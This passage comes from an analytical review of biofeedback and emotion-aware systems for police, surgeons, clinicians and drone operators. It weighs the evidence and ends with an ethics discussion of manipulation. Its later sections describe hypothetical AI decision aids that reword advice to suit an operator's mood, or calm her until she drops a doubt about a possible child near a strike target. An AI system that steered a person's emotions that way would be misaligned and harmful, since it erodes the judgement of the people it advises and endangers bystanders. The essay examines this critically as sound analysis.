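This training could reduce the swings that occur when an operator and a machine adapt at the same time, because an operator who reliably corrects her own state leaves the machine less to correct. However, Stephens and colleagues do not report the number of participants, which makes the result hard to evaluate, and the index measured engagement rather than emotion.

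### Training police with a zombie game

Researchers working with the Dutch police applied the same principle to decisions about shooting. In their game, DUST, the player stands in a virtual car park and shoots hostile zombies while sparing harmless ones. *Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* reports a first study with nine male police trainers, in which slow, deep breathing widened the player's field of view. A later version responds to heart-rate variability instead. When variability is low, the edges of the picture close in, imitating the tunnel vision people can experience under stress.

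*Preparing The Heart for Duty* (Michela, van Peer and colleagues, 2025) tested the later version with 109 police trainers. Fifty-seven of them played nine sessions over about a month, some with feedback and some without. The rest played once without feedback. The researchers assigned people by availability rather than at random, and there was no sham group.

Even so, the staggered introduction of the feedback gives good evidence that it worked. In the second session, only some of the trained group had it. Their heart-rate variability averaged 60 milliseconds, compared with 38 for those still playing without it, and the gap largely closed when the others got the feedback too. In the ninth session, which had no feedback, variability was 32 per cent higher than in the first, so the trained group had learned to raise it without the signal.

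They could also do it outside the game. In a final test, each trainer heard a radio message describing a violent suspect, then pointed a weapon at a screen. A man who matched the description appeared and took a phone out of his pocket. The trained group had higher heart-rate variability than the control group (59 milliseconds against 44), but 43.4 per cent of them shot the man, compared with 40.4 per cent of the controls.

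That test was too small to show whether the training works. Each person made only one decision that counted, and 23 of 53 trained people and 19 of 47 controls shot wrongly. These results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 16 percentage points in wrong shots to a rise of about 22. Michela and colleagues acknowledge that the task was poorly suited to measuring behaviour.

The heart data are ambiguous too. The two groups' average heart rates were almost identical during the test, at 87 and 88 beats per minute. The heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, so slow, deep breathing makes the intervals between beats vary more. The trained group's higher variability may therefore come mainly from breathing as the game had taught them, rather than from feeling much calmer.

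A second trial of DUST, released as a preprint in 2026, tested whether the training carried over to other tasks. It compared 55 people who played the game eight times with 52 who played once, and both groups did three laboratory tasks before and after. In one task, they had half a second to shoot an opponent who drew a gun, but had to hold fire if the opponent drew a phone. The trained group's heart-rate variability during this task rose from 110 to 153 milliseconds, while the control group's stayed at about 95. But against an opponent who signalled danger, wrong shots fell by the same amount in both groups, from 17 to 12 per cent in the trained group and from 14 to 9 per cent in the control group. Reaction times did not differ either. This is stronger evidence than the single phone test because each person made many decisions.

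The trained group did improve more at counting backwards in sevens under pressure. Their longest run of correct answers rose from 20 to 32, while the control group's rose from 32 to 36. But the trained group had started well behind, so they had more room to improve, and they still finished slightly lower.

In the remaining task, people decided whether to approach a figure who might give them money or pull a gun, sometimes with a burst of loud noise. Approaching the figure brought money 40 per cent of the time and a gun 40 per cent of the time, while avoiding it brought each 10 per cent of the time. After training, people avoided the figure less often. When the threat was high and the reward low, avoidance fell from 77 to 70 per cent, but it barely changed in the control group. The researchers had predicted this and regarded avoidance as costly. Whether approaching was better depends on how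 much a person minds the gun and the noise.

The evidence for long-term effects consists of questionnaires. A month after training, 73.5 per cent of the trained people who replied said it had helped them regulate stress. Yet their average rating of how well they did so was 3.31 out of 5, up from 3.27 before. The control group had no follow-up, and nobody measured heart-rate variability or shooting again. The skill clearly carried over to tasks without the device soon after training, but this trial cannot show whether it lasted a month.

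### Heart training and wrong shots

The most promising results on decision-making come from a police programme called iPREP. *The International Performance, Resilience and Efficiency Program Protocol* (Andersen, Arpaia and colleagues, 2024) describes about 24 hours of training, usually over two or three days. Officers learn a "reset" breath, a deep breath in followed by a one-second pause and a long breath out. They practise it in staged incidents with actors and can watch their own heartbeat trace laid over a video of their performance.

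Instructors in the programme look at an officer's heart-rate trace and behaviour together, and they don't give officers a target heart rate. They do this because, according to Andersen and colleagues, nobody can interpret a change in heart rate without knowing what was happening at the time. This approach is better than using a fixed stress threshold.

*Testing the Efficacy of a 1-Day Police Decision-Making and Autonomic Modulation Intervention* (Di Nota, Arpaia and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies found a four-day version of the intervention reduced lethal-force errors, which meant shooting when the officer should not have or failing to shoot when it was necessary. The benefits lasted up to 18 months. If these results hold, they are the best evidence that officers can learn to control their arousal and then make better decisions without a device.

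But the published trials of the programme had only 12, 18 and 57 officers, and the smallest compared six trained officers with six others. During the training, officers also rehearsed difficult incidents and instructors commented on their tactics, which could reduce errors even if the officers never saw their heart rates. A trial that gave both groups the same rehearsals, but gave only one the heart signal, would show how much the signal contributes.

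Di Nota and colleagues tested a one-day version with 187 Canadian officers. The 82 who could return within two weeks received the training, and the other 105 went on a waiting list. Among the trained officers, the error rate fell from 3.7 to 1.9 per cent immediately afterwards and was 3.4 per cent a year later. In the waiting-list group, it was 4.9 per cent at the start and 6.5 per cent after a year. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 65 of the 187 officers came back for the final test.

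The researchers concluded that one day of training is not enough, and Andersen and colleagues, who developed the programme, cite the trial as a reason not to shorten it. But the data do not show whether one day is enough. Each officer faced five scenarios before the training and a single scenario with three decisions afterwards, so the error rates imply roughly 15 errors in 410 decisions before and 5 in 246 after. With so few errors, even a halving of the error rate could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The lower error rate after training is not good evidence that the training worked either, because the later scenario was different and the waiting-list group did not take it.

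Heart-rate variability can also rise after other kinds of training. In *A novel integrated training program for police pistol use*, Liang, Ji and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 police cadets to slow breathing, mindfulness, both or neither. Heart-rate variability rose in all three trained groups, including the mindfulness-only group. A rise after a biofeedback course is therefore weak evidence that the device helped, unless researchers compare people who receive the signal with people who do not, as in the second session of DUST.

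### Steadier hands and better judgement

Most of these outcomes concern movement or attention, such as how long a person can steer through boundaries, how close their shots land to the centre of a target, or how fast they tap a light. These skills matter for an operator who has to hold a laser steady on a moving vehicle, but the outcomes do not show whether the operator is right to aim at it.

Shoot/don't-shoot tasks come closer to judgement, but an officer can make fewer wrong shots just by shooting less. To separate this from a real gain in accuracy, Michela and colleagues used a standard measure of sensitivity:

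d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is shooting a hostile target, a false alarm is shooting a harmless one, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an officer shoots 90 per cent of hostile targets and 20 per cent of harmless ones. Then d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12. If training makes the officer more cautious, the rates might fall to 80 and 10 per cent. Now d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, which is again 2.12. The officer shoots half as many harmless people but is no better at telling them from hostile ones.

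In the 2025 trial of DUST, the trainers shot fewer harmless zombies by the end, but d′ did not clearly improve. Trainers did not play better in sessions when their heart-rate variability was higher. In the 2026 trial, d′ in the game rose from just under 1.9 to just over 2.1, but the control group had played only once, so practice could explain the rise.

Even d′ does not measure the whole judgement. The cautious officer in the example spares more harmless people but misses more hostile ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is, which no body signal can show. Treating a high reading as a sign that someone is ready to decide would be a particular mistake. *Heart rate variability in police research* (Andersen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that police forces should not use heart-rate variability to select staff or judge officers' fitness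 for duty.

The phone test in the 2025 trial resembles the sensor operator's situation more closely than the flying tasks do. A normally trusted source had told police trainers that the man was dangerous, but what they saw contradicted it. Despite their experience, about four in ten shot him, and those who had learned to control their heart rhythm did no better. The sensor operator, too, may need help questioning the software's label more than she needs help steadying her pulse.

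An accurate display could give her some of that help by prompting her to ask why her arousal is rising. But most of these devices also teach people to lower their arousal, whatever caused it, because the heartbeat gets louder, the picture narrows or the instruments fail when it rises. The training by Prinzel and his co-authors, which first taught people to recognise their state, might suit her better, and so might a plain reading with no target.

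Researchers could test this in a drone simulator by hiding an unmarked bystander in a few of many planned strikes and giving operators true feedback on their arousal, sham feedback or none. The main outcome would be how often operators noticed the bystander and spoke up, compared with how often they delayed a strike when nobody was there. A second test a month later, without the device, would show whether they had learned anything that lasted.

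## What has been found among clinicians?

Hospital researchers can check what happened to the patient, but they have more often measured only the clinician's feelings, pulse or skill. A French study that followed patients found fewer major complications after operations that surgeons began with more signs of stress. Many other medical systems monitor patients' emotions, so they provide only indirect evidence about operators.

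### When the system reads the patient

*Closed-loop EEG-based neurofeedback and brain-computer interface interventions for mental health* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies of systems that read people's brain waves and respond in real time. Most participants were patients with conditions such as post-traumatic stress, attention disorders and chronic pain.

One trial involved 84 patients having a heart procedure for an irregular heartbeat. Some used a meditation app with a headband that classified their brain activity as active, calm, relaxed or meditative and adjusted the sounds and pictures to match. They reported less anxiety than patients given usual care. Their average pain was also lower, at 4.6 out of 10 compared with 5.7, and they needed less of the painkiller fentanyl. But the comparison group didn't meditate with a sham signal, so the meditation may have helped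 more than the headband did.

The reviewers rated none of the 25 studies as having a low risk of bias. They had some concerns about five and rated nine as high-risk. The other eleven were technical studies that did not test a treatment's effectiveness.

Even excellent results in patients would not show whether these methods are useful for staff. A patient on the operating table can give the app their full attention and benefits simply from feeling less afraid, whereas a surgeon has to keep operating, and feeling calmer helps the patient only if the surgeon then operates better. One study in the review came closer to working conditions by giving 55 volunteers a lesson whose pace a system adjusted every six seconds to suit their mental load. The adjustment had no clear advantage on its own, but people learned more when the researchers also paid them for doing well.

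### Stress in the operating theatre

Stress usually worsens surgeons' technical performance in simulators. *The effects of stress on surgical performance* (Tam, Bateman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies, 15 of them in simulators. Under stress, people generally took longer, moved their instruments less economically and made more errors.

In many of these experiments, researchers created stress by adding noise, time pressure or a second task. A second task takes up attention even if it doesn't upset anyone, so some of the harm may have come from distraction rather than stress. The stress also came from outside the operation, whereas a surgeon alarmed by bleeding is reacting to the patient.

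Simulated emergencies are more realistic. In one, 20 surgical trainees had to deal with unexpected bleeding, and novices who reported more stress took longer to find its cause and control it. In another, a simulated patient had a severe allergic reaction during an operation. The 20 trainees' teamwork and communication did not get worse, although the researchers thought the scenario might not have been stressful enough. Both involved surgeons, so they are only indirect evidence about ambulance crews and emergency departments.

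The four studies of real operations were small. One followed a single surgeon, who made more technical errors when heart-rate variability indicated more stress. In another, 15 trainee surgeons showed poorer awareness and decision-making when they reported more stress. None of the 19 studies showed that a surgeon's stress had caused a worse outcome for a patient.

Awtry and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications*, studied 793 operations by 38 surgeons in Lyon. The surgeons wore chest monitors, and the researchers compared each surgeon's stress reading in the first five minutes of an operation with that surgeon's usual level. They then followed the patients for 30 days. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were and how risky the surgery was, a higher stress reading was associated with 37 per cent lower odds of a major complication.

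The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a reduction of 2 to 59 per cent. Deaths and long stays in intensive care also appeared less common after a more stressed start, but these differences could be due to chance.

This result doesn't contradict the simulator studies. The first five minutes usually come before anything has gone wrong, and a little tension at the start may sharpen a surgeon's attention even if later panic would do harm. The tension may also have had no effect of its own. Walter reports in *Heart surgeons may deliver better outcomes during stressful procedures* that the researchers could not say whether the better outcomes came from the change in heart rhythm or from whatever caused it. For example, a surgeon who had thought hard about what could go wrong might start out both tenser and better prepared.

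The measure is also ambiguous. Awtry and colleagues used the LF:HF ratio, which compares slow variations in heart rhythm with fast ones, and treated a higher ratio as a sign of stress. In a trial with nurses, other researchers treated a rise in the same ratio as a sign that biofeedback was working. The nurses were breathing six times a minute, which is slow enough to shift the variation caused by breathing into the slow band. A high ratio in a surgeon could therefore mean tension or slow, controlled breathing. If slow breathing was often the cause, the Lyon result might show the benefit of composure.

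Almuhini, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*, found only nine studies, with 74 participants, that met their criteria for comparing heart rate variability across surgeons or procedures. The studies differed greatly, and none offered a standard for comparing surgeons of different ages or experience. A hospital would therefore have little basis for setting a stress limit for its surgeons.

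### Training staff to calm themselves

Most trials that show clinicians their own physiological signals do so during training, away from patients. In *Enhancing wellness*, Cantone, Urban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies of biofeedback for healthcare staff and reported consistent improvements in stress, anxiety and resilience. The outcomes they reviewed concerned the staff's wellbeing and physiology, not the care their patients received.

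In a 2011 Canadian trial, perceived stress fell among 21 physicians who used a device for five minutes at least three times a day over four weeks. Another 19 physicians served as controls. In a study in Taiwan of 135 psychiatric nurses who had experienced violence at work, two forms of biofeedback training reduced depressive symptoms, but only the smartphone version clearly reduced work stress. *Biofeedback Intervention for Stress and Anxiety among Nursing Students* (Ratanasiripong, Ratanasiripong and Kathalae, 2012) describes a trial that randomly assigned 60 students to biofeedback or no training during their first clinical placement. Stress stayed level in the biofeedback group and rose in the other.

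These results are encouraging, but extra attention or belief in the device could explain them. Macedo, Vega and colleagues used a better comparison in *Effect of cardiovascular biofeedback on nursing staff stress* (2023). They randomly assigned 128 nursing staff at a Brazilian hospital to breathing games controlled by their heartbeat or to an online jigsaw puzzle, then excluded 13 and analysed the results of the other 115. The puzzle group also wore an ear sensor, as a placebo. Both groups had eight ten-minute sessions over three weeks.

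Biofeedback did not reduce reported stress more than the puzzle did. On the work-stress scale, the average fell from 1.9 to 1.7 with biofeedback and from 1.9 to 1.8 with the puzzle. One common measure of heart-rate variability rose by 20 milliseconds with biofeedback and by 15 with the puzzle. Another, the LF:HF ratio, did differ between the groups, but it jumped from 2.9 to 9.2 in the first training session, which suggests it reflected the slow breathing more than any skill the nurses had learned.

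Cantone and colleagues list this trial's heart data as a benefit but omit that the intervention showed no effect on reported stress, so "consistent" is too strong a word for the evidence. A short break with a jigsaw might help a stressed nurse about as much as the intervention.

Burnout, a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment from work, requires a different kind of detection. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. A wearable or voice system meant to detect it would need to be checked against these over months, because a flat voice or poor sleep could also come from a run of night shifts. A detector that measured only high arousal could miss clinicians who had become numb. Tam and colleagues cite a review in which surgeons who reported burnout were 2.5 times as likely to make medical errors. Accurate detection could therefore help patients, but only if the hospital responded,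 for instance by changing the rota. Clinicians may also hide their exhaustion if they expect to be punished for it.

### Showing supporters a client's emotions

Some systems show a helper what another person is feeling. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, tested one with 12 trained peer supporters, who offer emotional support without being licensed professionals. Each texted for about half an hour with a distressed client simulated by a language model. The system displayed an emoji, a named emotion and graphs of the client's valence and arousal beside the chat, and it also suggested replies.

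The display showed the emotion the language model was meant to express in each message, so it didn't have to detect anything. Even so, only three supporters used it actively. Two looked at the arousal graph to confirm it was time to end the conversation, and one changed tone when the client's mood appeared to drop. Three others glanced at it occasionally, and six used it little or not at all. Some did not understand terms such as "valence". One of the active users found the display helpful but also stressful to watch.

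The display therefore affected the timing and tone of a few supporters' messages. The study cannot show whether it improved the messages, because every supporter had the display and no real client judged them.

Six mental health professionals reviewed the conversations and often thought less of the replies than the supporters did. When the client wrote about wanting to "escape from all these", one supporter immediately offered solutions. An expert said the supporter should first have gently explored what the client meant, in case there was a risk of harm. The experts also criticised long messages and early advice. Sim and colleagues point out that practical advice and personal stories can be legitimate in peer support, so the experts and supporters disagreed partly about what good support is.

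The experts rated the display as helpful in 40 per cent of the conversations. One noticed that the graph showed the client's mood improving after poor replies that should have annoyed a real person, so a supporter who trusted the graph would have learned to repeat the mistake.

The researchers also recorded the supporters' heartbeats, but the readings did not consistently match how the supporters said they felt. One expert suggested tracking supporters' emotions through their typing and messages to help prevent burnout, and another thought tracking could be useful if researchers validated it carefully. The main results do not include the supporters' own opinions about being tracked.

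### A decision aid that watches the clinician's face

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *AXAI-CDSS*, built a decision-support system meant to detect the clinician's emotions. It analyses data from the phones and fitness trackers of people who use cannabis, estimates when they were intoxicated, and explains its estimates in a chat. Every two seconds during the chat, a camera checks the face of the person asking the questions, and software analyses the emotion in what they type.

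The system ignores neutral expressions and gives extra weight to negative emotions, such as anger and fear, when it works out the user's overall mood. If the user seems anxious, confused or angry, GPT-4 answers in a more supportive tone and avoids complex terms. It also describes results in words such as "high probability" unless the user asks for the numbers.

Twelve people compared this version with one that had no emotion recognition. On ten-point scales, they rated its answers as more personal (8.0 against 6.5) and clearer (8.6 against 6.7). But only one was listed as a physician, and several had no medical experience. They rated the answers without treating anyone, so the test didn't measure clinical decisions or patients' health. The paper also reports an average accuracy above 0.85, but that figure is for detecting cannabis intoxication, not for reading clinicians' faces.

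It is also unclear how much the face reading contributed. Zhang, Chung and colleagues credit much of the improvement to how they worded GPT-4's instructions, and those instructions could make answers clearer without a camera.

Clearer answers are useful, but users can prefer an answer that leads them to a worse decision. For example, a physician might look angry because the system's explanation doesn't fit the patient. If the system responds with a gentler answer and fewer technical terms, it could hide the detail that would have shown whether the physician or the system was right. A proper test would give clinicians cases in which the system was sometimes wrong, and compare how often they noticed the errors with and without the emotional adjustment.

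### When the operation is going wrong

A surgeon's pulse might rise sharply because a blood vessel has torn and the surgeon can't see where. A monitor would measure this accurately, but the stress is a response to the danger to the patient, and lowering the surgeon's pulse would not close the vessel.

Experienced surgeons' arousal seems to follow the demands of an operation. In *How Does Surgeons’ Autonomic Physiology Vary Intraoperatively?*, del Rosario, West and colleagues (2023) monitored the heartbeats of 26 staff during 16 operations at a London transplant centre. Senior surgeons' hearts sped up more in high-risk operations, such as kidney transplants, than in low-risk ones, and more when they were operating than when a trainee was. Trainees showed less arousal in the high-risk operations, and nurses showed about the same in both.

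The researchers describe the senior surgeons' responses as well calibrated and suggest that sensitivity to risk comes with experience. They did not test whether surgeons who responded this way operated better. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the calmest person in the room is the fittest to continue. A simple stress alarm would tend to flag the senior surgeon during the riskiest work and miss a trainee who had not recognised the danger.

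Difficult operations can also make stress look harmful when it isn't. In this invented example, a hospital compares complications in 200 operations:

| Operations | Complications when the surgeon was stressed | Complications when the surgeon was calm |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Easy | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Stressed surgeons have fewer complications than calm ones in both difficult and easy operations. They have more overall only because most of their operations were difficult. A system trained on the totals would act to calm them. Calming every surgeon would raise the number of complications from 31 to 40 if arousal was helping the stressed surgeons concentrate, but would make no difference if they were simply better prepared.

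Awtry and colleagues adjusted for the risk of each operation to avoid this kind of mistake. Danger that develops during surgery, such as bleeding, is much harder to adjust for, because bleeding can cause stress and stress can then make the bleeding harder to control. The study of a single surgeon's errors has the same problem, since an error may cause the surgeon's stress.

The anaesthetist could respond to the reading more usefully by addressing the danger, for example by asking the surgeon what was happening, calling a second surgeon or having blood brought to the theatre. The sensor would help only if it gave a warning before the patient's monitors did, or before the surgeon asked for help. Researchers could test this by comparing when these three events happened in recordings of real operations. They would also need sensors that worked for the whole team. In London, del Rosario and colleagues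 had to leave out all the anaesthetists because they kept moving out of range.

Calming would still help a surgeon whose hands were shaking or who kept searching in the same wrong place, but it would have to wait until someone was pressing on the wound to slow the bleeding. The surgeon might then have time for a slow breath and a second look. An earlier message to relax would only distract the surgeon.

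## When does steering an operator's emotions become manipulation?

A surgeon who hears a message to relax knows its purpose and can ignore it, but a vibration that feels like a slow pulse can calm people who don't know it is meant to. Secrecy is only part of the problem, because an operator can know exactly how a system is calming her and still drop a doubt that nobody has answered.

### A false heartbeat

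The clearest experiments use false feedback, a misleading signal about the wearer's own body. *EmotionCheck* (Costa, Adams and colleagues, 2016) tested a wrist device on 67 students who had to give a presentation. For some students, it vibrated 60 times a minute, and the researchers told them this was their own heartbeat. Others felt the same vibration without an explanation, felt their real heartbeat, or felt nothing. Students who believed the slow vibration was their own heartbeat were less anxious than those who felt their real heartbeat or nothing.

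Sun, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, reviewed 25 studies of bodily feedback and concluded that the slow vibration in EmotionCheck worked only when wearers thought it was their heart. But the results they list include no significant difference between the explained and unexplained vibrations, which weakens that conclusion. Seven of the reviewed studies, including the EmotionCheck study, varied the explanation. In five, the signal worked better, or worked only, when people believed it came from their own bodies. Most of the participants were students, and the reviewers rated only four of the 25 studies as good.

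Costa, Guimbretière and colleagues (2019), in *BoostMeUp*, moved the idea to a smartwatch. As Costa summarises the experiment, 72 people took maths tests under high pressure. Those who felt a slow beat became less anxious, had higher heart-rate variability and scored better, while a fast beat had the opposite effects. Maths problems have right answers, so the higher scores are better evidence of a benefit than a drop in anxiety alone, but they don't show that a slow beat would help anyone judge a strike.

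Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, hid the purpose of a wristband designed to calm its wearer. They told 52 people that it measured blood pressure, and nobody suspected what it was really for. The participants then had five minutes to prepare a speech on animal research. For 25 of them, the band kept vibrating with a double beat about 20 per cent slower than their resting pulse. For the other 27, the researchers switched it off after ten seconds. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, average anxiety rose from 30 to 38 with the vibration and from 33 to 47 without it. Skin conductance also rose less with the vibration, but heart rate did not differ between the groups.

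Some of the researchers worked for the company behind the wristband. The comparison group felt almost no vibration, so any gentle rhythm might have worked as well as a slow one.

EmotionCheck suggests that people infer from a slow pulse that they are calm. Azevedo and colleagues think the body responds to the slow rhythm itself, as it does to slow music, so they distinguish their method from false feedback. If they are right, the effect could survive full disclosure, because slow music can calm people who know why it is playing. But their study does not rule out the explanation based on belief, because someone who thinks a band is checking their blood pressure could easily take its beat for their own pulse.

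The effect also varies between people. Keio University's *Smartwatch-Delivered Artificial Heartbeat Stimulation Reduces Anxiety* (2021) reports that an artificial heartbeat slowed the heart under stress, such as public speaking, mainly in people who sense their own bodies accurately. Over longer periods, it may not matter much whether the vibrations are based on the wearer's heart rate. In *Evaluating Doppel’s impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD*, an eight-week trial of the wristband that Azevedo and colleagues used, symptoms fell about as much when they were not. Some wearers found the band irritating or distracting, which would be a serious drawback four minutes before a strike.

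False reassurance can also make people feel calmer without calming their bodies. In one experiment that Sun and colleagues review, researchers told some of 60 men about to give a speech that they were physiologically calm. These men reported the least anxiety, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But their heart rates changed more than the other men's. An operator whose screen showed a falsely low stress score might feel calm without being any better able to make decisions.

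### The wearer's real heartbeat

A device could amplify the wearer's real heartbeat instead. Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback* because they thought EmotionCheck and BoostMeUp relied on signals that were deceptive or did not follow the heart in real time. They analysed data from 26 people who watched frightening and funny film clips. During each clip, a watch vibrated in time with the person's own heart, played back a stranger's heartbeat, or did not vibrate.

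The true heartbeat made no overall difference to how much the clips changed people's feelings. Those who said they were good at using their bodies to calm down seemed less disturbed by the frightening clips with the true heartbeat than with the stranger's, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they had made. With 26 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

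The students in EmotionCheck were likewise more anxious when given their real heartbeat than when given a false slow one. Engineers therefore have an incentive to mislead wearers, because a false heartbeat may calm people better than their real one.

Accurate feedback can still steer a decision. In *Heart versus head* (Powell, Puustinen-Hopper and colleagues, 2017), 58 students played an investment game for small sums against a computer they believed was a person. As investors, they handed over a larger share of their money when the screen showed a live "attention" score from their own brain activity than when it showed their own heart rate or nothing. When returning money, they gave back more if the screen showed a heart reading, whether it was supposedly their own or their partner's. An engineer could therefore influence an operator's decision by choosing which accurate reading to show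 her.

### What makes an influence manipulative

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) instead treats an influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Other writers ask whose ends the influence serves, since manipulators typically use people for purposes those people don't share.

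These accounts give different answers about what a system might do to the sensor operator.

| Case | Is it hidden? | Does it bypass her reasoning? | Whose ends does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen suggests a slow breath and says why | No | Hardly, because she chooses whether to take it | Hers, if she can ignore it without a penalty |
| Her wristband gives a false slow heartbeat, which she agreed to before the shift | She knows it can happen, but not when | Yes | Hers, if she was free to refuse |
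| The software rewords its advice to suit her mood | Usually | That depends on what the new wording leaves out | That depends on what the developers reward |
| The system calms her until she stops doubting and complies | Not necessarily | Yes, if nobody has answered the doubt | Those of whoever wants the strike |

The breathing prompt is the easiest to defend, and it doesn't need deception to work. In *Efficacy of a Vibrotacticle Breathing Pacer in Presence of a Cognitive Stressor*, Miri, Jusuf and colleagues built a device that vibrates at a pace the wearer can breathe along with. People who used it during a demanding mental task were about a third of a standard deviation less anxious than a control group, a fairly small effect. But even an open prompt could become manipulative through its timing. If it appeared only when the sensor operator disagreed with the software, she could learn to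 treat her disagreement as a symptom of stress.

The false heartbeat is harder to judge. By agreeing to it in advance, she accepts that her wristband will sometimes mislead her, much as a patient in a drug trial accepts that the pill may be a placebo. Her consent answers most of the objection that she was deceived, but it doesn't remove the risk to the people on her screen, who haven't consented.

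That risk exists because people use their own heartbeat as evidence about what they are looking at. In an experiment by Borkovec and Glasgow, which Sun and colleagues describe, volunteers looked at pictures of snakes while hearing what they believed was their own heart beating steadily. Afterwards they were less afraid of a live snake than volunteers who heard the same sounds but thought they were just noise. If a false heartbeat stayed at 60 beats per minute while the sensor operator looked at the small figure near the farmhouse, she could likewise conclude that the figure was nothing to worry about.

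### Advice that adapts to a mood

Rewording looks milder because it does not act on the operator's body. Whether it is manipulative depends on how it affects what the operator understands. Tretter, in *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities*, regards nudging as highly manipulative even when a system cannot read emotions. That is too broad, since a reminder to check the edge of the picture is a nudge but is not manipulative.

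Richter, Schütze and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention*, studied 24 students who answered questions from a virtual robot. The robot estimated how willing each student was to take risks and explained how each answer had affected the estimate, while software monitored the student's face for bursts of arousal. These bursts were unrelated to whether students later remembered a factor in the estimate, but more bursts went with a poorer understanding of whether that factor had raised or lowered it. Arousal may have interfered with understanding, or a confusing explanation may have caused both the arousal and the poorer understanding.

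A more worrying result came from a programming error that made the robot give most of the students a wrong explanation of one factor, their attitude to the future. The researchers had earlier asked some students to recall a frightening event and others a happy one. Of the 15 frightened students, 80 per cent later gave the answer that matched the robot's explanation, compared with 44 per cent of the 9 happy ones. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but it raises the possibility that frightened people are less likely to catch an AI system's mistakes.

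Richter and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which highly aroused people were more likely than calm people to follow AI advice that came with a guided explanation. Calm people preferred advice with no explanation. Together, these findings suggest that an agitated operator might follow explained advice more readily while understanding it less well. Software that measured her arousal could then choose the format most likely to win her agreement.

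*Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (Schütze, Richter and Wrede, 2025), from the same research group, proposes a system that responds to arousal with a question instead. The system monitors the user's face and heart rate while it explains its advice. If it detects a reaction, it asks whether the user sees a problem, checks that they have understood, and then asks whether they object to a particular factor. It can also show what the advice would be without that factor. The aim is a well-informed decision, even if the user disagrees with the advice. Nobody had tested the model when the paper came out, but it would give the sensor operator an opening to mention the child.

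A system can drift towards manipulation even if nobody intends it. In an invented example, software recommends 100 strikes, and 90 of the recommendations are right. Operators who read plain wording accept 81 of the right recommendations and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. When the wording suits their mood, they accept 88 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Total acceptance rises from 84 to 96, and the number of correct decisions, including rejections of wrong recommendations, rises from 88 to 90. Developers who rewarded either acceptance or overall accuracy would choose the mood-based wording, although operators would approve more than twice as many mistaken strikes.

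### Calming away a doubt

Suppose the sensor operator says there may be a child at the farmhouse. The screen shows a high stress reading and prompts her to breathe slowly for a minute, then to confirm the target. She breathes, feels better and confirms, but nobody has taken another look at the figure.

Under the first account in the table, this is not manipulation, since nothing is hidden. The account based on reason handles the case better, because the system removed her doubt without giving her any evidence against it. The question of whose ends the system serves needs more care in a military setting, where operators routinely carry out other people's purposes, and following an order is not in itself being manipulated. But the commander's legitimate purpose includes sparing civilians, and a system that silences a warning about a child helps meet the four-minute deadline at the expense of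 that purpose.

On another account, from the philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), manipulators try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulators themselves think the situation calls for. A commander who privately thought the operator's alarm was justified, and calmed her anyway, would be manipulating her. An engineer who sincerely believed that all high arousal was harmful would only be making a mistake. This distinction assigns blame fairly, but the danger to the child is the same in both cases.

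The same breathing exercise would be harmless, and perhaps useful, if the system kept the camera on the figure and asked the operator to look again before asking for her decision. Being calmer would then help her investigate her doubt.

### When the influence is open

Disclosure may not remove most of the danger, because influence can work even when it is partly disclosed. Powell and colleagues advertised their experiment as a study of how biofeedback affects economic decisions, and the readings still changed how much money the students handed over. The students knew the topic, though not necessarily which way the researchers expected each reading to push them.

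Changing how people feel does not always change what they decide. Richter and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system used explicit nudges to counter the effect of emotion. The nudges changed people's emotions but had no significant effect on their decisions.

But decision-support software can also give reasons. An operator who knows that it is presenting a case for a strike can challenge that case, but with four minutes to decide, she may fail to rebut it even when she is right. A label telling her that the system adapts to her mood may therefore be weak protection.

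### Music, training and commanders

Armed forces and hospitals have long shaped how their staff feel. Training accustoms people to fear, slow music lowers their arousal, and a good commander speaks calmly to a frightened crew. Few people would call the commander manipulative just because a calm voice affects the body as well as the mind.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that influencing emotion without giving reasons is always wrong, but it is a weaker defense of steering the doubtful operator. If a commander soothed her until she stopped mentioning the child, most people would call that manipulation, so the human precedent counts against a machine that did the same.

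A wristband also differs in practice from training and from a commander. People have time to question training because it happens before the decision. Everybody in the room can hear the commander, the operator can answer back, and the crew can report afterwards what the commander said. A wristband acts privately on one person, and in a closed loop it can measure whether the last vibration worked and adjust the next one. A badly chosen setting could affect every crew that used the software, whereas a commander's bad habits affect only the people nearby.

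Costa suggested in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018) that a future device might predict when people will feel anxious and calm them before they realise they are stressed. That could be a relief before an exam, but at a ground station it could prevent an operator from ever asking herself why the picture made her uneasy.

### A target for an adversary

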